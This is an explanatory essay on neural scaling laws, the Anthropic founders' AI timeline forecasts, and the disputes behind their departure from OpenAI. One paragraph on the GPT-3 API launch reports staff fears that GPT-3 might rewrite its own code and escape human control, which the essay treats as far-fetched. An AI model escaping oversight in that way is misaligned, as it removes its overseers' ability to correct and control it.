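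In the news test, about 80 people per model read short articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written them. Guessing would give 50 percent. Readers were right 76 percent of the time with the smallest model and 52 percent with GPT-3, and by this measure most of the improvement came at smaller sizes.

GPT-3 also did well on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. It answered 71.2 percent of the questions without looking anything up, slightly better than a fine-tuned system that could search millions of documents. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it scored 71.8, just ahead of a fine-tuned version of the much smaller BERT-Large but far behind the best fine-tuned system at 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. None of the eight models could reverse the letters of a word. GPT-3 also struggled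 with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

Some of these scores may be too high. The researchers had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They compared the model's scores on all the questions with its scores on those that were certainly not in the training text, and in most cases found hardly any difference.

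### How far did GPT-3 confirm the hypothesis?

GPT-3's results supported the weak form of the scaling hypothesis. Brown and colleagues found that the loss kept following a power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute, though they thought the curve might be bending slightly. Because the formula held so far beyond the range in which researchers found it, this result is much better evidence than a good fit to old data.

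GPT-3 also supplied some of the evidence the scaling-law paper had lacked. Kaplan and colleagues had written that it was still important to learn whether a lower loss leads to better performance on tasks people care about. In the GPT-3 paper, a lower loss did lead to better performance on most of the tests. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a discussion in which participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from enlarging the model and its training data. Several expected the trend to continue with much larger models.

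"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, was guarded about the strong form of the scaling hypothesis. It said that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", because predicting text treats every token as equally important and gives a model no experience of the physical world. It suggested adding goals learned from people, reinforcement learning, and images. Five of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the paper, so at least in public, they did not claim in 2020 that next-word prediction would be enough by itself. Amodei's safety team had been working on the first suggestion, learning goals from people, since 2017.

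### The Chinchilla correction

The advice on dividing up compute lasted about two years. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues reported on more than 400 models they had trained at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best balance between model size and amount of training text in three ways. In the easiest to follow, they trained models of several sizes with the same amount of compute, giving the smaller ones more text, and plotted the loss against model size. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, which was the best one for that budget. They repeated this for nine compute budgets to find how the best size grows with compute.

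All three methods gave nearly the same result, that parameters and tokens should both grow roughly as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested this on a large model. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent, Gopher 60.0 and GPT-3 43.9. Because Chinchilla was trained on more text, its training data was more likely to include test material, a problem the researchers acknowledged for some other benchmarks. But Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on so many kinds of test that leaked questions are unlikely to explain the result. A further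 limitation is that the researchers compared only one pair of large models.

By this standard GPT-3 was badly undertrained. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of its size should be trained on about 4 trillion tokens (3.7 trillion in one place and 4.2 trillion in another), at least twelve times as many as GPT-3 was. With the same compute, the first of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods implies a model of roughly 50 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens, which would also have been much cheaper to run.

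Their formula for the loss shows where GPT-3 fell short:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>β</sup>

*E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists the fitted constants: *E* = 1.693, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. For GPT-3, the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.22. These figures are rough, since OpenAI used different text and split it into tokens differently, but a larger model could have removed very little of GPT-3's loss.

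The constants are open to dispute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the third method, questions the very narrow confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for it. With its constants, GPT-3's penalty for too little text drops to about 0.13, still twice the penalty for size. The reanalysis also brings the third method's results closer to those of the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main conclusions hold even after sizeable changes to the data.

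### Why did the two studies disagree?

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the fixed learning-rate schedule. In the earlier study, the learning rate fell over about 130 billion tokens for every model. After 10 billion tokens, for example, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than it would have been in a run planned to end there. This made short training runs look less effective than they are. They also pointed out that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

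Pearce and Song found that the main cause was simpler: the scaling-law paper had left embeddings out of its parameter counts. One of the paper's small networks had two layers and a width of 128. By the paper's count it had about 390,000 parameters, but its embeddings contained another 6.6 million. Doubling the width and depth of such a network multiplies the counted parameters by eight but the total by only about 2.3. Leaving out the embeddings therefore makes the best model size appear to rise faster with compute than it really does. In GPT-3 the embeddings are less than half a percent of the total, so the distortion is negligible at the sizes for which OpenAI needed the paper's advice.

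To test the explanation, Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, restricted it to models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used, and left out the embeddings. The exponent for model size was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule had only a small effect, in the opposite direction to what Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted.

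In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the old scaling law on two collections of text, then got the new one by correcting three problems: the compute of the network's last layer had not been counted, the warm-up was too long, and the training settings had not been tuned separately for each model size. The first overlaps with Pearce and Song's explanation. The warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 50 million parameters needs only about a billion tokens in total, so its ideal run would have ended before the warm-up did. Like Pearce and Song, Porian and colleagues found that the gradual fall in the learning rate was not essential.

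Both teams support the Chinchilla exponents and trace the error to practices that distort results for small models, though they weigh the causes somewhat differently. The formulas fitted the data very well, but extrapolating from them gave poor guidance for models a hundred times larger.

Researchers are still revising the formulas. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the formulas to models all trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, then used them to predict runs with other ratios. The 2020 formula explained about half of the variation in those runs, and Chinchilla's explained about three quarters. *Skaling* (2026) combines elements of both formulas and mostly predicts better than Chinchilla's.

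More compute still lowered the loss predictably, so the belief that the founders took from the 2020 paper held, and a laboratory that divided its compute better could get even more from it. The returns also look better with *E* included. Pearce and Song give an exponent of 0.178 for the part of the loss that a better model could remove, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of that part. But the correction made text a much more serious constraint. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens. The founders had left OpenAI more than a year earlier with a recipe in which the need for text grew slowly.

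### Loss, abilities and dates

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over many tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular skill. According to the 2020 formula, going from 13 billion parameters to 175 billion lowers the loss by at most about 18 percent, and the jump in three-digit addition can't be predicted from that figure. Kaplan and colleagues expected surprises of this kind. They compared the smooth fall in loss to economic growth, which can look steady in total even though the inventions behind it can't be seen in the total. Emergent abilities like this one make it hard to predict what a larger model will be able to do, including what harm it could do.

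The formulas also contain no term for time. They estimate the loss for a given amount of compute, but not when anyone will be able to afford that compute, or what loss would correspond to human-level work. Anyone who wanted to predict a date had to add assumptions about budgets, chips and the supply of text, and choose a level of loss to count as the goal.

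## How did scaling results become a forecast, and how sure were the founders?

A formula for the loss contains no dates, so the founders needed further premises to turn it into a forecast. Anthropic published the fullest version of their argument in March 2023. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's loss falls predictably as training compute grows.
2. A lower loss brings broader ability.
3. Compute will keep growing fast, because training a model is still cheap beside the largest scientific projects.
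4. No obstacle will stop progress on the way.
5. AI systems may therefore match people at most intellectual work within about a decade.

The first step had the best evidence, since GPT-3's loss was close to the predicted curve. But in August 2023, Dario Amodei told Patel that the scaling laws were "starting to bend", as several companies' published results showed. He wasn't worried, because he thought the last fractions of a bit of loss might matter most. They might be what separates a physics paper by Einstein from one by another physicist. He may be right, but his argument makes the loss a poor warning sign, since he would expect great progress whether the curve stayed straight or flattened.

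### From loss to ability

The second step is the hardest to test. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* took the benchmark scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper and projected them to larger sizes, because the scaling laws don't give such scores directly. This approach is reasonable, but it only works for abilities that someone has thought to measure.

Amodei partly explained sudden abilities by suggesting that they may develop gradually before they become noticeable. He told Patel that a model's chance of answering a sum correctly may rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 and then one in 1,000, long before the model starts getting it right. He still considered specific abilities very hard to predict.

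Anthropic estimated what more compute might achieve by looking at earlier models. It attributed most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to a 250-fold increase in compute, and guessed that the best models of 2023 used 50 times as much compute as GPT-3. It expected compute to grow by a further factor of about 1,000 over the next five years. Many of the staff felt that a jump that large could bring human-level performance on most tasks.

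On a logarithmic scale, which suits scaling laws, the coming jump was only a quarter larger than the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 (3 powers of ten versus 2.4). Under the 2020 formula, it would lower the loss by 29 percent, compared with 24 percent for the earlier jump. Whether a second jump of about that size leads to human-level work is a matter of judgement. Anthropic admitted this in a footnote and added that the vast majority of its internal disagreement was about this intuition.

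Three years later, Amodei (2026) was less careful, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power increases, and linking to the 2020 scaling-law paper. The formulas in that paper predict only the loss, with steeply diminishing returns.

### How fast would compute grow?

Anthropic wrote that in the mid-2010s the compute used for the largest models was growing tenfold each year. The research organisation Epoch AI later measured roughly fivefold growth a year. The table shows how much difference this makes, and its last row gives the rate implied by Anthropic's forecast of a 1,000-fold increase in five years.

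| Growth per year | Total growth after 5 years | Total growth after 10 years | Time to grow 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100,000 times | 10 billion times | 3 years |
| 5 times | 3,125 times | about 10 million times | 4.3 years |
| 4 times | about 1,000 times | about 1 million times | 5 years |

So Anthropic's forecast did not depend on the tenfold rate, and was slightly below what Epoch AI later measured. The choice of rate also has little effect on the dates. Counting from March 2023, compute would have grown 1,000 times by March 2026 at the fastest of these rates, by mid-2027 at the middle one and by March 2028 at the slowest. An error in the estimate of how much compute a human-level system needs would matter more. If it needs a further 1,000-fold increase, the date moves three to five years later, assuming someone can still pay for it.

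The tenfold trend had broken well before the founders left OpenAI. Gwern noted that GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

The claim that training was cheap is easier to defend, at least for a few years. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that training cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. Gwern had put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million, and thought a model a hundred times larger would cost at most 1% of what the Manhattan Project did.

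But the room for growth was limited. At GPT-3's prices, 50 times its compute would cost $250 million, though better chips had lowered that figure by 2023. Amodei told Patel that he expected spending on the largest models to rise about another 100-fold. One model could then cost as much as $25 billion, which is on the scale of big science. The comparison with big science therefore supports one more large jump, or perhaps two with cheaper chips. After that, revenue from AI would have to fund further growth.

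### What happened to the walls?

In the same 2023 document, Anthropic listed five "walls" that in 2019 had seemed capable of stopping progress: multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text), logical reasoning, speed of learning, transfer of learning between tasks, and long-term memory. It said that several had since fallen, and named multimodality and logical reasoning. Because Anthropic drew up the list in hindsight, it is weaker evidence than predictions made in 2019 would be.

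It was too early to say that reasoning had been solved. Five months later, Amodei told Patel that models were only beginning to prove relatively simple theorems and sometimes made "really dumb mistakes". Models improved a great deal afterwards, and in February 2026 he told Patel they were starting to do work at the level of a PhD or a professional.

Speed of learning and long-term memory are still problems. Models need trillions of words of training text. Patel illustrated the memory problem with his video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and what his audience likes. A language model might do a passable job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he had no way to help it improve over time as he would an employee.

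Amodei's first reply was that a model can read a million tokens at once, which might take a person days or weeks, and can learn from them while it works. He said programmers seldom complained that Claude was new to their company, because it could read the whole codebase. Patel objected that programming is unusual because so much of the necessary knowledge is written down. He added that the amount of text a model can take in had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, but much less since. Users also found that models got worse as they approached the limit, he said. Amodei thought this was an engineering problem.

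His second reply was that researchers had a good chance of solving on-the-job learning within a year or two, and that AI companies could earn trillions of dollars without it. So by 2026 he was no longer claiming that every obstacle would be overcome, since models might get most of the way without overcoming some of them. This view makes sense for someone running a business, but a system that cannot learn a job over six months is not obviously human-level.

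In 2023 Amodei also told Patel that if scaling did stop, the cause might be a shortage of data or compute, or the wrong network design. If it was none of those, he would blame next-word prediction, because the few tokens that matter in a difficult program could be outweighed by the many that don't. He thought all of this unlikely, and even the last problem would only have led him to try a different training objective.

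### Scaling a second kind of training

That different objective would have been some form of reinforcement learning. Amodei has changed his mind more about how much of it was necessary than about scaling in general. He told Patel that in 2020, after seeing how much GPT-3 had learned, he wondered whether to do as much reinforcement learning as pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2023 he thought this had been a mistake, and that teaching models to do longer tasks would not take much more compute.

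By 2026 reinforcement learning had become a second thing to scale. Amodei told Patel that scores on a wide variety of tasks were rising by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in training time. He said other companies had published similar results for mathematics competitions. He also expected models to generalise once their training tasks became varied enough, as had happened between GPT-1 and GPT-2.

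Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law like the one for pre-training. The published curves are weaker evidence than the 2020 results because a test score cannot go above 100 percent, so a straight line must end. Mathematics and programming also have answers that a computer can check. Amodei said his one small fundamental doubt, even over long periods, was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He already saw skills carrying over from checkable work to work like this, however.

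### What the founders said, and when

Nearly all the dated forecasts come from Dario Amodei. How confident the other six were is much less clear.

| Period it describes | Forecast | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About a 50% chance that scaling would lead where he hoped | Recollection, February 2026 |
| 2020 | Scaling would keep working, but might not be the most efficient path | Recollection, August 2023 |
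| March 2022 | Reaching general intelligence with more parameters alone is possible but unlikely | Contemporary |
| March 2023 | Very large effects "perhaps in the coming decade"; the overall picture is more likely right than not (Anthropic) | Contemporary |
| August 2023 | In two or three years, a model could seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Contemporary |
| October 2024 | "Powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer | Contemporary |
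| March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Contemporary |
| February 2026 | 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years; even odds on one to three years | Contemporary |
| June 2026 | Powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer" | Contemporary |

The 2019 figure matters most for the founding but is the least reliable. Amodei gave it seven years later and did not say exactly what had the 50 percent chance. In telling Patel about it, he contrasted it with his present confidence in reaching the "country of geniuses", his phrase for a great many copies of a system at least as capable as a Nobel Prize winner. He may not have had so specific an outcome in mind in 2019. Still, the figure is slightly more credible because a founder might have chosen to remember a more flattering one.

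The 2022 interview is better evidence because Anthropic had no product to sell yet. The host of the Future of Life Institute podcast asked why adding parameters would not eventually be enough. Amodei answered that amateurs write most of the text on the internet, so a model that perfectly imitated everything people write about chess would not play like the world champion. He also raised two limits from the GPT-3 paper, that models lack physical experience and that training gives every word equal weight. He said a big enough model might get the important words right anyway, but it might need more chips than anyone could build.

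He called pure scaling a "straw version" of the hypothesis. In his own version, researchers would add reinforcement learning, images, and tools such as internet access, and would then have to scale up each combination massively. This is more plausible than relying on size alone, but its timing is harder to predict because it depends on inventions as well as budgets.

In its 2023 document, Anthropic said its general picture of rapid progress was more likely right than not, but acknowledged that working on AI might have biased its view. In the footnote, it made the narrower claim that publicly available facts support a chance of more than 10 percent of broadly human-level AI within a decade. It meant this estimate as a minimum that outsiders could accept, and did not count improvements in algorithms. Anthropic argued that with so much at stake, the picture only had to be too plausible to dismiss.

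Amodei has sometimes used more certain language than his estimates. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage through powerful AI "inevitable". A month later, he put the chance of reaching powerful AI within ten years at 90 percent. He has also remembered at least one forecast as firmer than it was. He told Patel that his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* had predicted powerful AI for 2026 or perhaps 2027, but the essay gave 2026 only as an early possibility. A few weeks after the essay, he mentioned both years to Fridman by extending the recent rate of progress, so he may have confused the essay with that conversation.

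Anthropic's spending on computing capacity is a poor guide to how strongly Amodei believes the technical forecast, because it also depends on when he expects the revenue to arrive. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying all the capacity it could if a country of geniuses was one to three years away. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $10 billion, after growing tenfold in each of the previous two years. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year for the end of 2027 and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. He was confident about the technology but unsure how quickly customers would adopt it, and thought revenue might lag the technology by one or two years, conceivably five.

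### Other views from 2020 to 2022

Gwern was bolder than the founders about scaling but vaguer about dates. In 2020 he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's decades-old estimates that computers would be powerful enough for the first sub-human systems in the 2020s, and thought those estimates were holding up. He considered models with trillions of parameters affordable and useful. He asked whether the decade would bring "sigmoid or singularity", meaning progress that levels off or keeps accelerating, but did not choose. He was badly wrong in thinking that GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race.

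Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most systematic attempt to forecast a date. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, her method treats compute as the key bottleneck. She estimated how much compute such a system would need, how fast algorithms would reduce that amount, and how fast prices and budgets would change.

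Cotra based the first estimate on comparisons with biology. If a human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, it performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in its first 30 years, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. At the other extreme, repeating all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution would take about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Cotra put most of her weight on hypotheses between these two and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were too low. Her median date was around 2050. Covering the 17 powers of ten between the two extremes would take 17 years if compute grew tenfold a year and about 24 years if it grew fivefold, so the uncertainty about how much compute a system needs is much larger than the uncertainty about growth.

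Amodei was one of two technical advisers whose discussions with Open Philanthropy led to the report. Cotra warned readers not to treat it as his view, so we can't infer his own timeline from it. But by July 2020, while still at OpenAI, he had taken part in serious discussion of how to forecast AI timelines from compute.

The best-known sceptics disputed other steps. For *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 on everyday situations. Given a story in which someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker died. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had learned how people use words but very little about the world. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022), Marcus added that scaling laws are observations that could stop holding, and that predicting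 words is not the same as understanding them.

In October 2020 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, compared scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. The aeroplanes might break altitude records, he said, but they would never get there. The host of the Future of Life Institute podcast raised a similar objection with Amodei, saying that scaling is like adding fuel to a rocket that may not be pointing at the moon. Amodei replied that a rocket also needs guidance, but that it mainly needs fuel and an engine.

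Amodei and LeCun therefore agreed that a bigger text predictor would probably not be enough, but disagreed about whether researchers could add the missing parts to a language model or had to start from a different design. Progress since then favours Amodei, because reinforcement learning, images and tools have all made language models much more capable. The sceptics' examples are less convincing now, but their doubts about reliability have held up better, and LeCun can still say that nobody has built human-level AI.

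### How have the forecasts done?

Patel and Amodei both judged that the 2023 prediction about conversation had come true. Patel was still dissatisfied, because he had assumed that such a system would automate large parts of office work. But Amodei had warned in the 2023 interview that a model could pass this test without taking over AI research or seriously changing the economy.

The prediction about code is harder to score. Amodei made it in March 2025, so it was due by September. In February 2026 he told Patel that it had come true at Anthropic and for many of its customers. But *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put Claude's share of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 at over 80 percent. That figure does not confirm 90 percent even eight months after the deadline, though Claude's share of the code written may differ from its share of the code merged, since programmers discard some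 of what a model writes. Amodei called the share of lines a very weak criterion, because a model can write 90 percent of the lines while people still do much of the work of testing, planning and setting things up.

Productivity is a better measure, but the evidence on it conflicts. Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20 percent overall in February 2026, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. Patel cited a 2025 experiment in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but were about 20 percent slower. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, though the developers in the experiment had also been sure of theirs. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Amodei also recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs, rose from about 15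 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in 15 months.

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel it was very clear that the country of geniuses did not exist yet. His conditional forecast that June implies that powerful AI would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028, about a year later than the dates he remembers giving in 2024. He had allowed for an error of a year or two, so it is too early to call the original forecast wrong.

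Longer timelines have also lost support. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says Cotra was right about scaling but argues that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible. It places the current debate between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and attributes later dates mostly to people who expect the present approach to fail. This is one writer's reading of the debate. In 2022, Cotra had already moved her own median to about 2040.

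Amodei made another forecast in November 2026, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease would be "relics of the past", probably in less than a decade. Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* noted a major difference between what technology leaders say AI can do and what drug developers think possible. Even if the scaling laws hold, the forecast depends on clinical trials, regulators and factories. Amodei had made much the same point to Patel nine months earlier, observing that polio still exists decades after a vaccine was invented.

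## Why did the group leave OpenAI?

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving. According to OpenAI (2020), he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Chief executive Sam Altman wished them well and looked forward to years of collaboration. Amodei had told employees at a meeting earlier that month that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence.

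The announcement gave no sign of a quarrel, but companies rarely mention one when an executive leaves. Fuller explanations came later from the founders and reporters. Dario Amodei has given at least five, most recently in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang. Daniela Amodei gave hers in a talk at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published. Karen Hao covered the departure in *Empire of AI*. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of both companies for a 2026 article that the newspaper To Vima republished.

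| Date | Source | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | OpenAI | More research and less product development |
| March 2022 | Dario Amodei, Future of Life Institute | An organisation devoted entirely to scaling plus safety |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, Fortune | A stronger belief in scaling and in the need for safety work, among people who trusted each other |
| Late 2024 | Dario Amodei, Fridman | A different vision of how to bring powerful AI into the world |
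| 2025 | Hao | Safety, distrust of Altman and a wish for control |
| February 2026 | Dario Amodei, The Singju Post | Doubt that OpenAI was serious about developing AI in the right way |
| 2026 | Hagey and Jin, To Vima | Safety, along with disputes over power and credit |
| June 2026 | Dario Amodei, Chang | Distrust and dishonesty |
| June 2026 | Daniela Amodei, McDowell | A wish to build a company that put safety and responsibility first |

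Dario Amodei's explanation has shifted from his group's research plan to other people's character. In 2022 he said his group had been betting on scaling and safety inside a larger organisation, and wanted one that made every strategic decision with that bet in mind. In 2026 he told Chang that disagreements about safety would not have been enough to make him leave, since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he left because he felt he could not trust people whose values and motives were not what they claimed. His sister gives a gentler account, saying the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something".

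He may have been discreet at first, or the accusation may have grown with the rivalry. By 2026 the two companies were competing for customers and preparing to sell shares, and Anthropic's staff understood its brand strategy as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to OpenAI. But the quarrels began long before that strategy.

### Quarrels before the scaling laws

The Journal article traces the first of them to a shared house in San Francisco in 2016. The Amodeis lived there with Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's fiancé, who ran a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, a movement that took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and later its president, often visited. He argued that AI developers should tell the whole American public what was coming, while Dario Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be better to tell the government first. Brockman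 later saw this conversation as showing a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. His view is doubtful as a description of the companies today, because Dario Amodei has become one of the most outspoken public voices on what AI may do to society.

In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Ilya Sutskever to list what every employee had contributed. Between 10 and 20 percent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, which Amodei considered needlessly cruel. That autumn Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia or China was close to treason, and he thought about quitting.

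Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated the same years in an April 2026 New Yorker article, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Jack Clark told them that Brockman wanted to create a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which any country that refused to fund OpenAI would be in danger. Brockman says he was not serious. According to Farrow and Marantz, executives discussed the idea with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about leaving.

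After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay as long as Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised this, but Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire Altman himself if he did badly. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirmed that arrangement to the New Yorker. Brockman called it informal and said Altman had proposed it for purely altruistic reasons.

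The next fight was over the GPT project. Brockman wanted to join it, but Dario Amodei, then research director, was firmly opposed. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. At a staff meeting, Dario listed reasons to keep Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified that his preferences had been used in a fight between executives. Altman and Brockman eventually gave way.

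Control of the GPT project was valuable because OpenAI was scaling up language models through it, but the two sides were fighting over who should do the work, apparently not over whether it was worth doing. Amodei also felt that he got too little credit. He was annoyed when Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast, because Brockman had contributed less to it than he had, and angry to learn that Brockman and Altman hadn't told him they were going to meet Barack Obama.

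All of this happened before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling-law paper in January 2020, and much of it before GPT-2. The scaling laws therefore did not create the distrust, though they may have added to it later.

### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November.

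Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, but there is little evidence that the staged release divided its leaders. Deciding what to do next was harder, because a larger model might be more dangerous. Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, and that Altman agreed. If OpenAI got far enough ahead, it could use the lead to make the model safe before anyone else had one like it.

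This plan required OpenAI to keep its lead, but several of the future founders made that harder by writing the scaling-law and GPT-3 papers, which showed competitors that larger models would work and roughly how to build them. The plan also required OpenAI to resist selling access to the model as soon as it was ready, even though training ever larger models would cost a great deal of money.

### The Microsoft investment

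Microsoft agreed in 2019 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Amodei's main concern was a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. Tech Brew explains that the clause would require OpenAI to stop competing if another developer came closer to building AGI safely, and to let that developer use its resources.

According to the New Yorker, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands that put preserving this clause first, and Altman agreed to it. In June, when the deal was about to close, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and then made another colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this. The details come largely from Amodei's side, but nobody has offered a different version.

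Karnofsky, by then an OpenAI board member, had his own objection to OpenAI's creation of a "capped-profit" company, which would limit what investors could earn. He thought the terms undervalued the nonprofit that owned the company. Notes from the time record him voting against the change, but the minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

Amodei told Fridman that his group did not leave because it disliked the Microsoft deal, though he acknowledged many discussions about how to do the deal. His denial is consistent with the New Yorker account if he wanted the investment but objected to the terms and to Altman's conduct. He certainly wanted the new Microsoft chips the investment paid for, since he hoped to use all of them for GPT-3.

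The quarrel over the merger clause is also one of the few that belief in scaling could have made worse. Amodei later recalled that in 2019 he gave scaling even odds of leading where he hoped, and he may well have thought that OpenAI would need the clause within his own career. Someone who expected AGI only in the distant future would have seen Microsoft's veto as a technicality.

### Selling access to GPT-3

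In June 2020 OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API) for GPT-3. Customers could send text to the model and receive its output, but OpenAI kept the parameters on its own computers.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to Hao's *Empire of AI*, OpenAI's safety staff worried that GPT-3, which was unexpectedly good at writing code, might rewrite its own code and escape human control. After the launch they kept asking for tighter controls, but managers largely overruled them. The guide is a weak source. It calls Amodei the head of safety, for instance, when he was already vice president of research. The fear also looks far-fetched for a model that struggled to add four-digit numbers. The precedent was a more reasonable worry, because a company that sold GPT-3 within weeks of describing it would find it hard to hold back a more dangerous successor.

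OpenAI considered the API a cautious form of release. In the December 2020 announcement, Mira Murati, who had led the launch and was taking charge of research, product and partnerships, said that the company gained experience with safe deployment by using the models carefully in products. This argument has some merit, because a company that keeps the model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut customers off. But learning about safety through release reverses the order of Amodei's plan, in which safety work came first.

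The launch also reduced OpenAI's lead, which that plan depended on. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into large language models because of GPT-3.

Amodei denies that he left because of commercialisation. He told Fridman that he had been involved in it, and that the disagreement was over how to do it. Anthropic's later decision to sell access to Claude is consistent with this. Hao's sources complained mainly about how Altman reached decisions. In their view, he had made both the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 inevitable, while letting people who disagreed believe they had a say until it was too late. Some of them thought this way of running a company could one day be catastrophic. Hao also reports that the Amodeis described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

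### The last year

By then the executives were barely on speaking terms. In November 2019 Altman had tried to make peace by promoting Amodei to vice president of research. According to the Journal, he told the board in an email that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on".

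A few months later, Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to complain to the board. They denied it. He said he had heard it from another executive, so Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings started shouting at him. He told the New Yorker that this was not quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

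His suspicion was not absurd. Hao reports that several people in the group, including Dario Amodei, discussed their concerns about Altman with individual board members before they left. But she seems to be describing a later period, and raising concerns with board members is not the same as plotting.

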